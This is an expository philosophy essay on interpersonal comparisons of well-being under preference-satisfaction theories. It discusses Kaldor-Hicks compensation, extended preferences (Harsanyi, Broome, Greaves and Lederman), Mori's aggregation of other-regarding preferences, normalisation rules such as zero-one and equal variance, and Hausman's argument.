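Pearce would also drop the independence condition, even when rankings are all we have. If someone ranks many other options between *x* and *y*, that is some evidence that the gap between *x* and *y* is large. Sen was more cautious, because many options can fall within a small gap and a large gap may contain none. Both are right, but such evidence is useful only if there is already a fact about how large the gap is compared with someone else's.

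### Could we do without comparisons?

Harsanyi's third condition is a version of the Pareto principle, under which a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. We can apply it without comparing one person's gains with another's, but it rarely settles a choice. For the warehouse, it ranks both conversions above leaving the building empty but doesn't rank them against each other.

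Most real policies have winners and losers, as Feldman observes in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*. When Britain repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, people who bought bread gained and landowners lost. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that we could say the gains exceeded the losses only if we treated the people affected as in some sense equal. Robbins had said that science couldn't justify treating them as equal.

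Nicholas Kaldor, a former student of Robbins, proposed a way round this in 1939. Under his test, a reform passes if the winners *could* fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Kaldor thought that whether to pay the compensation was a political question on which economists had no special authority. Hicks took up the idea the same year because he feared that welfare economics would otherwise do no more than develop "an interesting ethical postulate".

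If the winners actually compensate the losers, the Pareto principle applies and we don't need to compare one person's welfare with another's. But suppose a rich commuter would pay $1,000 for a new road, a poor tenant living beside it would need $600 to put up with the noise, and nobody pays the tenant. The road still passes the test with $400 to spare, but the tenant has lost something worth $600 to them, and the commuter may hardly notice the gain. We can conclude that total welfare has gone up only if we assume that a dollar matters equally to both of them, which is itself an implausible comparison between people.

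If the test is meant only to measure efficiency, as a defender could say, it doesn't tell us whether the road is a good idea. The economist Ian Little pointed out in 1950 that anyone who recommends reforms because they pass the test is making a value judgement. The test also has a logical flaw, because a reform and its repeal can both pass it. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that this can happen when a reform produces more of one good and less of another. The winners may be able to compensate the losers, but once the reform is in place, those who would gain from reversing it may be able to compensate those who would lose.

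### People who want the same things

So far it may look as though the preference-satisfaction theory can't compare anybody with anybody. That isn't so. Adler and Decancq call a person's attributes together with their preferences a *history*, written *(a, R)*, and endorse what they call the Same History Principle:

If one person's history is *(a, R)* and another person's history is also *(a, R)*, they are equally well off.

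In their example, Isaac and Jules have the same preferences and the same income, health, length of life and so on. If nothing that determines welfare differs between them, it is hard to see how one could be better off. The principle doesn't require anyone to examine and compare their minds.

Deference already lets us rank people who share the same preferences but live in different circumstances, and adding the Same History Principle lets us compare their gains too. Adler and Decancq imagine Stacey, for whom one change in circumstances matters more than a second. If Thom has the same preferences and goes through the second change, then the first change matters more for Stacey than the second does for Thom.

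A preference-satisfaction theorist can also use the principle to answer Robbins's visitor. If members of the two castes have the same preferences and the same circumstances, the theorist can say that the visitor is wrong, because nothing in anyone's preferences corresponds to the extra satisfaction he claims. If he means that his caste has more pleasant feelings, those feelings belong in the list of attributes, so the two castes' attributes differ.

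Harsanyi likewise wrote that comparing people's welfare would be no problem if everyone had the same utility function, because each of us could then work out how well off other people are by asking how well off we would be in their position. He thought the difficulty that arises when tastes differ was manageable for ordinary goods and the ordinary calamities of life. But he thought it might be insurmountable for something like a very esoteric kind of abstract art, whose admirers may be getting great enjoyment from it or deceiving themselves.

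Paul and Rob have different preferences, so neither principle determines which of them is better off. Suppose a measure of welfare satisfies both principles, and we multiply by ten the score of everyone who has exactly Rob's preferences. People with the same history still get the same score, and everyone still scores higher in the situations they prefer, so the new measure satisfies both principles too. We still need a separate *k* for every set of preferences, though no longer for every person. The visitor can also make a better argument, that his caste has nobler preferences and that satisfying them counts for ten times as much.

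### Are comparisons value judgements?

A sceptic can accept all this and say that where preferences differ, there are no further facts about welfare to find. On this view, when we say that a child gains more from a mosquito net than Donald loses by paying for it, we are making a value judgement about whose interests should take priority. The judgement may be excellent, and governments may have to make many like it, but the sceptic thinks that someone who disagreed wouldn't be mistaken about how well anyone's life was going.

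Treating comparisons as value judgements is more plausible for preferences than it was for Robbins's satisfactions, since there is no hidden quantity for us to be ignorant of. But it fits badly with how people use comparisons. Donald gives the money *because* he thinks the child will gain more. If that thought were only a decision to put the child first, his reason for putting the child first would be that he had decided to. A miser could also agree that the child would gain far more and keep the $5 anyway, which may be selfish but isn't contradictory. Robbins himself insisted that even if we knew a policy would increase total satisfaction, it wouldn't follow that we ought to adopt it. If the comparison and the recommendation are separate, showing that the comparison is also a value judgement takes further argument.

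The sceptic could reply that not every value judgement is about what to do. Perhaps "the child gains more" is a judgement about what is good for people, and depends on values as any claim about a good life does. That seems right, and it would allow the comparison to be true. But it does not help someone who wants to define welfare by preferences alone, because the values would have to come from outside Donald's and the child's rankings.

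Caradonna and Raines look for a common unit within the preferences themselves, to try to avoid bringing in outside values. For example, if everybody values each extra unit of some good at a constant rate, we can measure everyone's gains in units of that good. But some groups of people have several such units, and which policy has the largest total gain can depend on the unit used. They accept that choosing between the units then takes further economic or normative considerations.

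## Can preferences about other people's lives supply a scale?

Makena prefers meat to fish, and Laurence prefers fish to meat. We can't tell from their rankings whether Makena with meat is better off than Laurence with fish. But each of them might also prefer being one of these diners to being the other. An *extended preference* is a preference between being one person in one situation and being another person in another situation, each with that person's own tastes. Since Harsanyi introduced the idea in 1953, some economists and philosophers have hoped that extended preferences could make people's separate rankings comparable.

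Greaves and Lederman use the two diners to illustrate this. Suppose Makena ranks four alternatives, and we work out her vNM utilities from her preferences between lotteries over them.

| Alternative | Makena's utility |
|---|---|
| Being Makena and eating meat | 10 |
| Being Laurence and eating fish | 8 |
| Being Makena and eating fish | 6 |
| Being Laurence and eating meat | 0 |

On this ranking, Makena with meat is better off than Laurence with fish, which is a level comparison. We can also make a unit comparison, because Laurence gains 8 from having fish instead of meat, while Makena gains only 4 from having meat instead of fish. Both diners are now on one person's scale, so they don't have a separate *k* each. If we multiply Makena's numbers by ten, we have to multiply all four by ten, and Laurence's gain is still twice as large as hers.

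Harsanyi used extended preferences to argue for utilitarianism. He imagined an impartial observer who judges a society as if they had an equal chance of being each of its members, with that member's tastes. If the kitchen can cook only one dish, an observer with Makena's numbers would expect (10 + 0)/2 = 5 from meat and (6 + 8)/2 = 7 from fish, and would choose fish. In general, the observer ranks an outcome *x* by

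(1/*n*) × [*v(x*, 1*)* + *v(x*, 2*)* + … + *v(x*, *n)*],

where *v(x, i)* is the observer's utility for being person *i* in outcome *x*.

Nobody can choose whom to be, so these preferences never show up in behaviour. That is a serious objection only if "preference" just means a pattern of choices. Arrow pointed out that someone with an illness can prefer to be well even when nothing will cure them. A more serious problem is that Laurence has extended preferences too. If they differ from Makena's, we have two scales instead of one.

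### Would everyone rank the lives alike?

Harsanyi and Arrow both thought that everyone's extended preferences would coincide, as long as we described the lives fully enough. Arrow wanted the description to cover everything that affects a person's satisfaction, including the ability to enjoy wine as well as the wine itself.

Suppose one person would rather have an adventurous life and a taste for adventure, and another would rather have a quiet life and a taste for quiet. Harsanyi thought that something in their genes or upbringing must explain the difference, and that the psychological laws linking such causes to preferences were the same for everyone. He concluded that the two people disagree only because the descriptions of the lives leave out these causes. If the descriptions included them, both people should rank the lives in the same order.

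Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, shows where this goes wrong. Suppose that how much you care about comfort (*c*) and excitement (*e*) depends on your age (*t*), so that your utility is

*U* = (*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e*.

Your age shapes your preferences in this formula, but the formula doesn't contain any preference about age, so we can't use it to work out whether you want to be older. With 100 units of comfort and 10 of excitement, and logarithms to base 10, *U* is 1.2 at age 20 and 1.6 at age 60, which makes it seem that you would rather be 60. If we divide the whole formula by *t*/100, it gives 6 at age 20 and about 2.7 at age 60, although it still ranks every mixture of comfort and excitement exactly as you do at each age.

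Harsanyi's psychological laws would give us a formula of the same kind. The formula would be the same for everyone, but it would contain a different ranking of lives for each set of causes of preferences, so it would not give us a single ranking that everyone shares. Some things, such as education, both shape our preferences and are things we have preferences about. But even when I think about having a different education, the education I actually had still shapes my preferences.

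Greaves and Lederman borrow an example from Broome to make the same point. Olga values intellectual achievement more than high earnings, and Neil values high earnings more. Olga would rather be an academic who values academic work than a banker who values money. She would still prefer the academic's life if we added to the description that the banker's upbringing produced the banker's values, because her own upbringing affects her while she thinks about the banker's. Neil has the opposite preference for the same sort of reason.

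Broome finds another argument in Harsanyi and Arrow. If Olga had all of Neil's characteristics, nothing of Olga would be left, so that life would be exactly as good for her as it is for Neil. The same is true for anyone else who imagines being him. If people prefer whatever would be better for them, they must therefore all rank the lives the same way.

Broome accepts this argument except for the assumption that people prefer whatever would be better for them. One defence of the assumption is that Olga's preferences *make* a life better for her. But then they would also make it true that Neil is worse off than some academic, and it is hard to see how they could. Another defence is that rational and informed people prefer what is better independently of their preferences. In that case Olga or Neil must be irrational or ignorant, but they seem only to have different values. Broome doubts that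 there is an objective fact about which of the two lives is better.

In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) argues that what he calls "ordinalism", the view that information about people's well-being can come only from their preferences, is incompatible with comparing different people's well-being. He treats this as a refutation of ordinalism. The refutation works only if extended preferences are the only way to get comparisons out of preferences, and there are other candidates.

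### Can anyone prefer to be someone else?

It may not make sense to say that Olga would prefer to be one person rather than another. Adler imagines Sue Dean, born in 1980, comparing the lives of Cleopatra and Shakespeare. Harsanyi would have her imagine being in their positions. But Sue couldn't have been born when they were, since anyone born then would have been someone else. So she couldn't have ruled Egypt before the Romans took it, or written *Hamlet*. If we tell her to ignore everything she couldn't have been or done, we may leave out much of what made those lives good or bad.

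Sue can at least think "I am Cleopatra", as an actor might. Adler replies that Sue would then be treating Cleopatra's life as fiction, and that what we like in fiction is a poor guide to welfare. Sue might prefer a story about an addict who dies violently just after resolving to quit over one about a contented accountant. If amnesia made Sue forget who she was, she could take seriously the possibility that she was Cleopatra, but then she would lack the self-knowledge that well-informed preferences require.

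Adler has another objection, which applies even if Sue can imagine all this perfectly. Suppose one criminal is in prison and another got away with it. A spectator who believes that criminals deserve punishment might, on moral grounds, prefer to be the one in prison, but that doesn't mean the prisoner is better off.

Adler proposes replacing empathy with sympathy. Empathy means taking up another person's point of view, whereas sympathy means caring about them for their own sake. Sue can care about Cleopatra without imagining being her. She can ask whether, for Cleopatra's sake, she would rather that Cleopatra died of a snakebite after losing the battle of Actium or spent the rest of her life in a Roman prison. Sympathy also resolves the case of the two criminals, because someone who cared only about the prisoner would want him to be free.

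However, this method only compares different outcomes for the same person. To compare Cleopatra with Shakespeare, Sue would have to care only about Cleopatra and, at the same time, only about Shakespeare, which is impossible. For comparisons between people, Adler therefore says that an extended preference is a *judgement* that one person is at least as well off as another.

Greaves and Lederman object that this abandons the original project of basing comparisons on preferences. They also doubt that a preference could be a belief about what is better. If it were, the preference-satisfaction theory would imply that things are better for a person because that person believes they are. But believing that you are well off doesn't make you well off. Adler can reply that he treats the judgements as evidence about welfare, and that agreement among suitably idealised spectators would be strong evidence.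 That is reasonable, but a preference-satisfaction theorist still has to explain what the judgements are evidence of.

Greaves and Lederman think extended preferences are real preferences, and that the puzzle disappears once we see that people can have preferences about *properties*. In an example they take from the philosopher John Perry, Perry knows that someone in the supermarket is spilling sugar, but he straightens the sack in his own cart only when he realises that he is the one doing it. He has come to believe that he himself has the property of making a mess. Similarly, Makena can prefer having the property of being Laurence and eating fish, without wanting the impossible situation in which Makena is identical to Laurence. Greaves and Lederman write each alternative as a pair *(w, i)*, where *w* is a complete way the world could be and *i* is the person one would be in it. Makena's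 ordinary preferences compare only pairs in which *i* is Makena.

Makena can prefer to be Laurence while knowing that she is Makena, just as she can prefer to be cured of an illness while knowing that she will stay ill. This weakens Adler's point about fiction, since preferring something you know to be false isn't the same as enjoying it as a story. Spectators may still have moral reasons for their preferences. Greaves and Lederman deal with this by counting only self-interested preferences, so they still need a solution to the scope problem.

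### Respecting each person's own ranking

Even if extended preferences make sense, they may conflict with people's preferences about their own lives. Greaves and Lederman begin with two principles:

- **Ordinary preference satisfaction.** This is deference: welfare must follow each person's ranking of their own situations.
- **Strict unanimity.** If everyone would strictly prefer being one person in one situation to being another person in another, the first person is better off.

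To see how these can conflict, suppose that Olga could be an academic in poor health while Neil is a banker in poor health. Alternatively, they could swap jobs and both be in good health. Olga and Neil each care most about having the right career, so they both prefer the first arrangement for themselves. Everyone, including the two of them, agrees that for any given career it is better to be healthy, even in a job one doesn't want. The two principles then imply that:

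1. Olga as an academic in poor health is better off than Olga as a banker in good health, because she ranks her own life that way.
2. Olga as a banker in good health is better off than Neil as a banker in poor health, because everyone would rather be her.
3. Neil as a banker in poor health is better off than Neil as an academic in good health, because he ranks his own life that way.
4. Neil as an academic in good health is better off than Olga as an academic in poor health, because everyone would rather be him.

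The fourth step returns to the starting point, so Olga in poor health would have to be better off than herself in that same state. The theorist can't give up ordinary preference satisfaction without giving up the theory. The theorist could drop strict unanimity, but if welfare can go against extended preferences that everybody shares, it is hard to see what extended preferences are for.

Another response is that rational people couldn't have these preferences. Olga thinks that even if she were Neil, with Neil's love of banking, it would be better to be an academic. Harsanyi's *principle of acceptance* forbids this by requiring that when we imagine being another person, we rank that person's situations as they do.

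Harsanyi defended the principle as a form of consumer sovereignty, in which each person's own preferences define their interests. But Greaves and Lederman point out that someone can fully respect Petra's right to order meat and still think, "If I were Petra, with her tastes, I'd rather eat fish." The economist Prasanta Pattanaik argued that to experience Petra's situation, we have to imagine ourselves turning into Petra. Even if so, two people can imagine the same thing and feel differently about it.

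Greaves and Lederman conclude that the theorist faces a trilemma, depending on how much rationality and information the theory demands.

The principle of acceptance is false if it demands only consistency and knowledge of ordinary facts. Olga may think so little of bankers' values that she would want them to be frustrated if she had them. She can want this without being inconsistent or getting any facts wrong. The theorist can then escape the cycle only by overruling what people prefer for their own lives.

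The theory could demand more. Perhaps fully informed people would know who is better off than whom, and would be irrational to go against that knowledge. Then if one life is at least as good as another, every idealised person must rank it at least as high. The principle of acceptance follows, because ordinary preference satisfaction makes banking better for Neil, and Olga would have to accept that. But suppose Olga and Neil still disagree about whether it is better to be Olga the academic or Neil the banker. If either were at least as well off as the other, one of them would be violating the ranking requirement, so the two lives must be incomparable. That might be right about Olga and Neil, but one person with unusual values is enough to make any other two lives incomparable. If anyone in the country rationally regarded education as bad, we couldn't say that a life with more of it was even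 as good as an otherwise similar life with less.

Finally, the theory could require everyone's idealised preferences to match the facts about welfare exactly. This guarantees agreement, as Harsanyi wanted. But Robert then doesn't count as rational until he agrees with what Sarah would prefer if she were rational, so his idealised preferences depend on whether she exists, even if he has no concern for her. The theory also becomes circular. Greaves and Lederman compare it to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and that people are rational partly because they believe the truths of mathematics. And if Paul and Rob can count as rational only by agreeing about art and banking, at least one of them has to give up the values the theory was supposed to respect.

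The last option is consistent, so Greaves and Lederman haven't shown that a theory of extended preferences is impossible. But few people who are drawn to the preference-satisfaction theory because it defers to individuals would want this version.

### Merging rankings that differ

If we set the trilemma aside and let people's extended preferences differ, we need a rule for merging them into a single ranking of who is better off than whom. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) start with Adler's proposed rule that one life is at least as good as another exactly when everyone ranks it at least as high. This rule runs into the education problem again, because it gives every individual a veto.

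It is natural to look for a less timid rule, but Greaves and Lederman prove a relative of Arrow's theorem that makes one hard to find. They assume that rational people could rank lives in many different ways, and that the rule meets these conditions:

- If everyone strictly prefers one life to another, it is better.
- If one life is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.
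- How two lives compare depends only on how people rank those two.
- The rule treats people alike. It may give Annie's preferences extra weight when it compares Annie's own possible lives, as long as it does the same for Ben.

Unlike Arrow, Greaves and Lederman allow some lives to be incomparable, but any rule that meets the conditions still gives everyone a veto over a wide range of comparisons. They call such a rule "spineless".

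The proof uses a result by John Weymark. Without equal treatment, the other conditions imply that there is exactly one "oligarchy". This is a group that gets its way whenever its members agree, and any member can block a comparison. If the oligarchy left anyone out, we could swap that person with a member, and equal treatment would give us a second oligarchy. Since there can be only one, it must include everybody. Using vNM utilities instead of rankings doesn't avoid this result, for the reason Sen gave about Arrow's theorem.

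Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up the third condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives. Voting theorists like independence partly because it makes elections harder to manipulate, but that reason doesn't apply here because nobody is voting. One rule that violates independence is the Borda count, which gives each life points for its position in each person's ranking. Greaves and Lederman advise against using it because, if positions matter that much, we could compare positions in people's ordinary rankings without using extended preferences.

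Greaves and Lederman find the Kemeny-Young rule more promising. It chooses the overall ranking that reverses the fewest individual strict preferences between two lives. If 99 people think that education makes a life better and one person disagrees, ranking the educated life higher reverses one preference instead of 99, so the eccentric no longer has a veto. But the rule uses only rankings, so it gives us no unit comparisons. Greaves and Lederman suggest looking for a version that uses utilities, though they don't supply one, and they think the trilemma defeats extended preferences anyway.

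Counting reversals also has the odd consequence that whether Olga is better off than Neil could depend on how many people share her values. If enough admirers of banking moved into the country, Neil might become better off than she is, even though neither of their lives had changed. Depending on other people's values in this way seems acceptable when deciding what a country should do, but not when judging how well Neil's life is going.

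### Caring about what happens to others

People also have preferences about other people that don't involve being them, such as Donald's wish that the child have a mosquito net. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, asks what part such preferences should play in judging what is best for a society.

In Mori's model, each person has an outcome of their own, such as the school they attend, and a social outcome *x* lists everyone's. People have preferences over lotteries over social outcomes. Mori assumes that nobody cares how their own luck is correlated with other people's. We can then split person *i*'s utility into two parts,

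*u*ᵢ*(x)* = *s*ᵢ*(x*ᵢ*)* + *o*ᵢ*(everyone else's outcomes)*,

where *s*ᵢ covers what happens to *i* and *o*ᵢ covers what happens to others.

Mori then proposes *individual sovereignty*, the principle that if two lotteries differ only in what happens to one person, society should rank them as that person does. A law that makes a reluctant passenger wear a seat belt violates this principle. The passenger and the government agree that injuries are bad, but the government is imposing a more cautious attitude to risk than the passenger has.

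Mori's first theorem says that if society's own preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, it respects sovereignty exactly when it ranks outcomes by a weighted sum

*a*₁*s*₁*(x*₁*)* + *a*₂*s*₂*(x*₂*)* + … + *a*ₙ*s*ₙ*(x*ₙ*)*,

with positive weights. To see why, imagine getting from one social outcome to another by changing one person's outcome at a time. At each step, only that person's view of their own outcome can affect society's ranking, so the total change is a sum of separate changes, one for each person. All the *o* terms have gone. Even if the whole town wants Paul to give up painting and work at the bank, this can't count directly against his painting. The only thing that people's preferences about others can still influence is the weights.

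The theorem assumes that one person's outcome can change while everyone else's stays the same. If three people each get one of three houses, nobody can move unless somebody else does, so sovereignty doesn't apply. It would apply if there were a spare house that one person could move into alone. Paul and Rob's warehouse is like the three houses, because both men get whichever plan the council chooses.

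Harsanyi's aggregation theorem also ended in a weighted sum without saying what the weights were. Mori's second theorem fills them in, using the comparisons people already make when they care about one another. Suppose the council could rent a studio for Paul or an office for Rob. If someone is indifferent between the studio for certain and an even chance of the office, the office matters twice as much to them. Say that Rob's office matters half as much as Paul's studio to Paul, eight times as much to Rob, and twice as much to Makena. Mori's rule takes the geometric mean of these ratios,

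(1/2 × 8 × 2)^(1/3) = 2,

so society counts the office as twice as important as the studio.

In general, if *α*ᵢⱼ is the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*'s outcomes, society's weight for *j* is the geometric mean of *α*ᵢⱼ over all people *i*. This solves the problem of arbitrary scales. If we multiply Rob's utilities by ten, everyone's weight for them falls to a tenth, so society's weight does too, and the ranking of outcomes stays the same.

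Mori proves that, with at least three people, this is the only rule that meets three conditions. The most important is *independence of outside concerns*. When a decision affects only certain people, society should consider only everyone's preferences about what happens to those people. The rule must also adopt any preferences that everyone shares, and ignore who holds which preferences, so that Paul's concern for himself counts no more than Makena's concern for him. The third person matters because society's ratios must multiply in the same way as each individual's. If Rob's office matters twice as much as Paul's studio, and the studio three times as much as Makena's dinner, the office must matter six times as much as the dinner. An ordinary average is inconsistent even when comparing two things. Averaging the ratios 1/2, 8 and 2 makes the office 3.5 times as important as the studio, so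 the studio should be 1/3.5, or about 0.29, times as important as the office. But averaging the reversed ratios (2, 1/8 and 1/2) gives 0.875.

The second theorem needs another assumption, which Mori admits is strong. Everyone must care at least a little about everyone else, and must rank outcomes for each other person exactly as that person does, with the same attitude to risk. This is close to the principle of acceptance, except that Rob has to want for Paul what Paul wants for himself, instead of imagining being Paul.

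Mori cites evidence that people often don't care about each other in this way. Jacobsson and colleagues found in 2007 that people preferred giving others a health treatment to giving them cash. Other studies have found that in many medical settings people take fewer risks when deciding for somebody else. If people's concern for others doesn't follow the others' preferences even over money and medicine, it is unlikely to do so over careers and ways of life. Suppose Rob wants the best for Paul and thinks this means a job at the bank. Paul thinks the studio would be better for him, but Rob thinks it would be worse, so Rob has no positive ratio to contribute. The proof also depends on the assumption, because without it the three conditions no longer guarantee that society respects Paul's ranking of his own outcomes.

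Mori suggests treating the assumption as a moral requirement, so that people making decisions for others should respect their sovereignty. Rob would then have to agree that the studio is better for Paul, but he could still give it very little weight because he thinks painting in poverty is a waste of a life. His ratio would reflect what he thinks of Paul's values as well as how much Paul stands to gain, and the geometric mean can't separate the two.

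The rule can also reject a change that everyone wants. In an example adapted from Mori, a change would make Ann lose 17 units and Ben and Carl gain 16 each. Ann gives everyone's units equal weight, so she favours the change by 15. Ben and Carl each give full weight to Ann and themselves but only an eighth to each other, so each favours it by 16 + 2 − 17 = 1. Society's weights are 1 for Ann and 1/2 each for Ben and Carl, because the geometric mean of 1, 1 and 1/8 is 1/2. The change therefore counts as a net loss for society, since 8 + 8 − 17 = −1. A defender can reply that Ann supports the change out of generosity, and that a willing sacrifice is still a sacrifice. That is a good reply to the complaint that society is ignoring what Ann wants, but it doesn't show that each unit Ben gains should count for half as much as each unit Ann loses.

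Mori worries mainly about prejudice. If many people care less about members of some race or class, society will give those members lower weights. Someone with a large family may also get a higher weight than someone with no friends. Mori suggests that the theorem may be better understood as describing how political systems already compare people, in which case it helps explain why we need courts and constitutions that don't simply follow majority preferences. But as a measure of welfare, the rule makes a friendless person's broken leg matter less than a popular person's, even if the injury is equally bad for both of them.

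## Can each person's preferences be put on a standard scale?

Besides extended preferences, Greaves and Lederman discuss a "structuralist" approach, which bases comparisons on the structure of each person's own ranking. This is usually done by *normalisation*, which means rescaling everybody's utilities by the same fixed rule. We do something similar in elections when we count each ballot once, however much the voter cares about the result. A good enough rule would give us the missing *k* for Paul and Rob. Both men's utilities for the warehouse run from 1 to 5, so a rule that gives everyone the same range would set *k* at 1, and the council would build the studios.

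### Ranks, ranges and spreads

The crudest rule uses only the order of a person's options. With *n* options, person *i*'s score for *x* is

*r*ᵢ*(x)* = (options *i* ranks below *x* + half the other options tied with *x*) / (*n* − 1).

If there are no ties, the best option scores 1, the worst scores 0, and the others are evenly spaced between them. This is the Borda count on a different scale. It is fair in that everyone has the same set of points to give out.

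Trivial changes to the options can alter the result. By rank, the warehouse offices and studios tie, because Paul and Rob each put one first and the other second. Now suppose the office carpet could be grey or blue, and both men slightly prefer grey. With four options, the grey offices score 2/3 from Paul and 1 from Rob, while the studios score 1 from Paul and 1/3 from Rob. Adding a choice of carpet has broken the tie, and the offices win by 5/3 to 4/3. Tarsney (2019) objects to using the Borda count to decide what to do when we don't know which moral theory is right, because it depends on how we divide up the options and seems to turn a mere ordering into a measure of amounts.

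The zero-one rule keeps what vNM utilities tell us about the size of the gaps. It sets each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1:

*z*ᵢ*(x)* = (*u*ᵢ*(x)* − *u*ᵢ*(worst)*) / (*u*ᵢ*(best)* − *u*ᵢ*(worst)*).

If we multiply all of Rob's utilities by ten, the top and bottom of the fraction both grow tenfold and his scores stay the same. Relative utilitarianism is the view that society should choose the option with the highest total of these scores. It is appealing because nobody gets more influence by having bigger numbers, and moving one person from their worst option to their best counts as much as doing the same for anyone else. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed in *Relative Utilitarianism* that, for preferences over lotteries, it is the only rule that satisfies a weakened set of Arrow's conditions.

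It may seem odd to let two extreme options set the whole scale. The equal-variance rule uses all the options, by dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation,

*σ*ᵢ = √([(*u*ᵢ*(x*₁*)* − *m*ᵢ)² + … + (*u*ᵢ*(x*ₙ*)* − *m*ᵢ)²] / *n*),

where *m*ᵢ is the average of the person's utilities. The standard deviation measures how widely the numbers spread around their average. After the division, everyone's spread is 1.

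These rules can give different results. Suppose Ann badly wants A and hardly cares about anything else, while Ben likes B and C equally and places no value on A or D.

| Option | Ann | Ben | Zero-one total | Equal-variance total | Equal-variance total without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.38 | 2.22 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.24 | 2.34 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

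Option B wins under the zero-one rule, by 1.1 to 1. Option A wins under the equal-variance rule, which stretches Ann's numbers more because her standard deviation is about 0.42 and Ben's is 0.5. But if we delete D, which neither of them ranked above any other option, Ann's standard deviation rises to about 0.45, Ben's falls to about 0.47, and B wins under the equal-variance rule too.

### Giving everyone an equal say

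Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, tentatively defend equal variance. They mostly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but they think their arguments also bear on comparisons between people. They judge a rule by whether it gives everyone an "equal say".

They argue that the zero-one rule fails this test. Suppose Sophie is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident that lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer is at her door, and she could save her family by lying. Under the zero-one rule, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as those ten billion lives are on the utilitarian one. Sophie therefore has to tell the truth, even though she is almost sure that she should lie. The absolutist theory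 puts nearly every option at the top or bottom of its scale, so almost every choice is of the highest importance on that theory. Ben's preferences also put most options at the extremes, which is why equal variance gives him less influence than the zero-one rule does.

Sen objected that other rules are also even-handed, such as setting everyone's worst option at 0 and making each person's scores add up to 1. For Ann and Ben, A wins under this rule, by about 0.91 to 0.59. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that some rules are fairer than others. Suppose one person dreads one option out of four and likes the other three equally, and another person longs for one option and dislikes the other three equally. Their preferences are mirror images, but under Sen's alternative the first person's scores run only from 0 to 1/3, while the second's run from 0 to 1.

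Their first argument for equal variance is geometrical. Treat Ann's utilities as a point in space with one coordinate for each option. A person who is indifferent between all the options has the same number for every coordinate, and has no effect on which option gets the highest total. We can therefore measure how much say Ann has by the distance from her point to the nearest point of complete indifference. If we measure this distance in the ordinary way, it is proportional to the standard deviation of her utilities, so giving everyone an equal say means giving everyone the same variance. But if distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument supports the zero-one rule. They admit that ordinary distance isn't obviously the right measure.

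Another argument for equal variance uses the idea of voting power. Suppose we don't yet know how much weight each person's preferences will get, and we give one person slightly more. On average, this should benefit that person by the same amount whoever they are, measured on the normalised scale itself. Equal variance is provably the only rule that meets this condition. If we count only how often the extra weight changes the decision, and ignore how much the change matters to the person, a different rule meets it.

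These are reasonable arguments about how to share out influence, but it is less clear what they have to do with welfare. How much Ann gains from A, compared with what Ben gains from B, surely doesn't depend on whether D is available. The zero-one rule has this problem too. Suppose we add an option E that Ann likes no more than C and that Ben thinks is as far below A as A is below B. Ben's scores for A and B become 0.5 and 1, so A now beats B by 1.5 to 1.1, although nobody would choose E. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about related work with the same three philosophers, notes that every normalisation that respects unanimity and has no dictator will violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. Dhillon and Mertens accept this. If preferences are our only evidence, we can tell how strongly Ann prefers A to B only from how she compares both with other things.

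A standard scale works better if it covers everything that could happen to a person. Suppose a hospital can either set Ann's broken leg or repaint the waiting room in Ben's favourite colour. If the scale covers only these two options, each person goes from 0 to 1, so the options tie. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also prove that normalising separately for each decision can lead to choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. They therefore normalise across all the decisions that might arise. Calculating a variance across all of them requires a weight for each possible option, and they propose using how probable the option seemed before any evidence came in. But people differ about these probabilities too, so we would have to adopt one set for everybody, and the size of Ann's gain would depend on which set we chose.

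A normalisation, which puts each person's preferences on a standard scale, might be meant as an account of how people's utilities really compare, a fair way to treat people whose utilities really differ in size, or a fair compromise where there is no fact about how their utilities compare. Only the first could complete a definition of welfare, and showing that a normalisation is fair doesn't show that it compares utilities correctly. For example, a tax office can think it fair to allow everyone the same deduction for work expenses without believing that everyone spends the same.

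### Hausman's argument

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that anyone who defines welfare as preference satisfaction has to use the zero-one rule, whether or not it is fair. Grilo (2026) summarized the argument in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, and Hausman called the summary accurate.

Hausman takes utility to be only a person's position in their own preference ranking. If all we have is an order, he thinks we can compare only three positions: the top, the bottom and somewhere in between. Counting the options above and below a position doesn't help, because there is no single right way to count them, and once we include lotteries there are infinitely many on both sides. Von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) utilities help only if they have an upper and a lower limit, since otherwise everyone is infinitely far from both ends. If they have both limits, a person's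 zero-one score is the fraction of the distance from bottom to top that they have reached. Hausman's scale covers everything a person has ever conceived of, so removing option D from a menu doesn't change it.

Suppose Ira and Jill each have everything exactly as they want it. Hausman argues that they are equally well off if welfare is preference satisfaction. Ira can't have more preference satisfaction than Jill, because neither of them could have any more. Ira might have more pleasure or achievement, but those aren't welfare according to the preference-satisfaction theory. James Griffin had called the zero-one rule "just false", because we don't all reach the same peaks and valleys. Hausman answers that, on this theory, nothing could make one person's peak higher than another's.

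Suppose Iris and Conrad are healthy village schoolteachers. Iris's ideal life is a cottage, a garden and a few good friends, while Conrad wants to rule an empire. Iris is indifferent between her present life and a lottery with a 99% chance of her best life and a 1% chance of her worst, so she scores 0.99. Conrad is indifferent between his present life and a lottery with an 80% chance of his best life and a 20% chance of his worst, so he scores 0.8.

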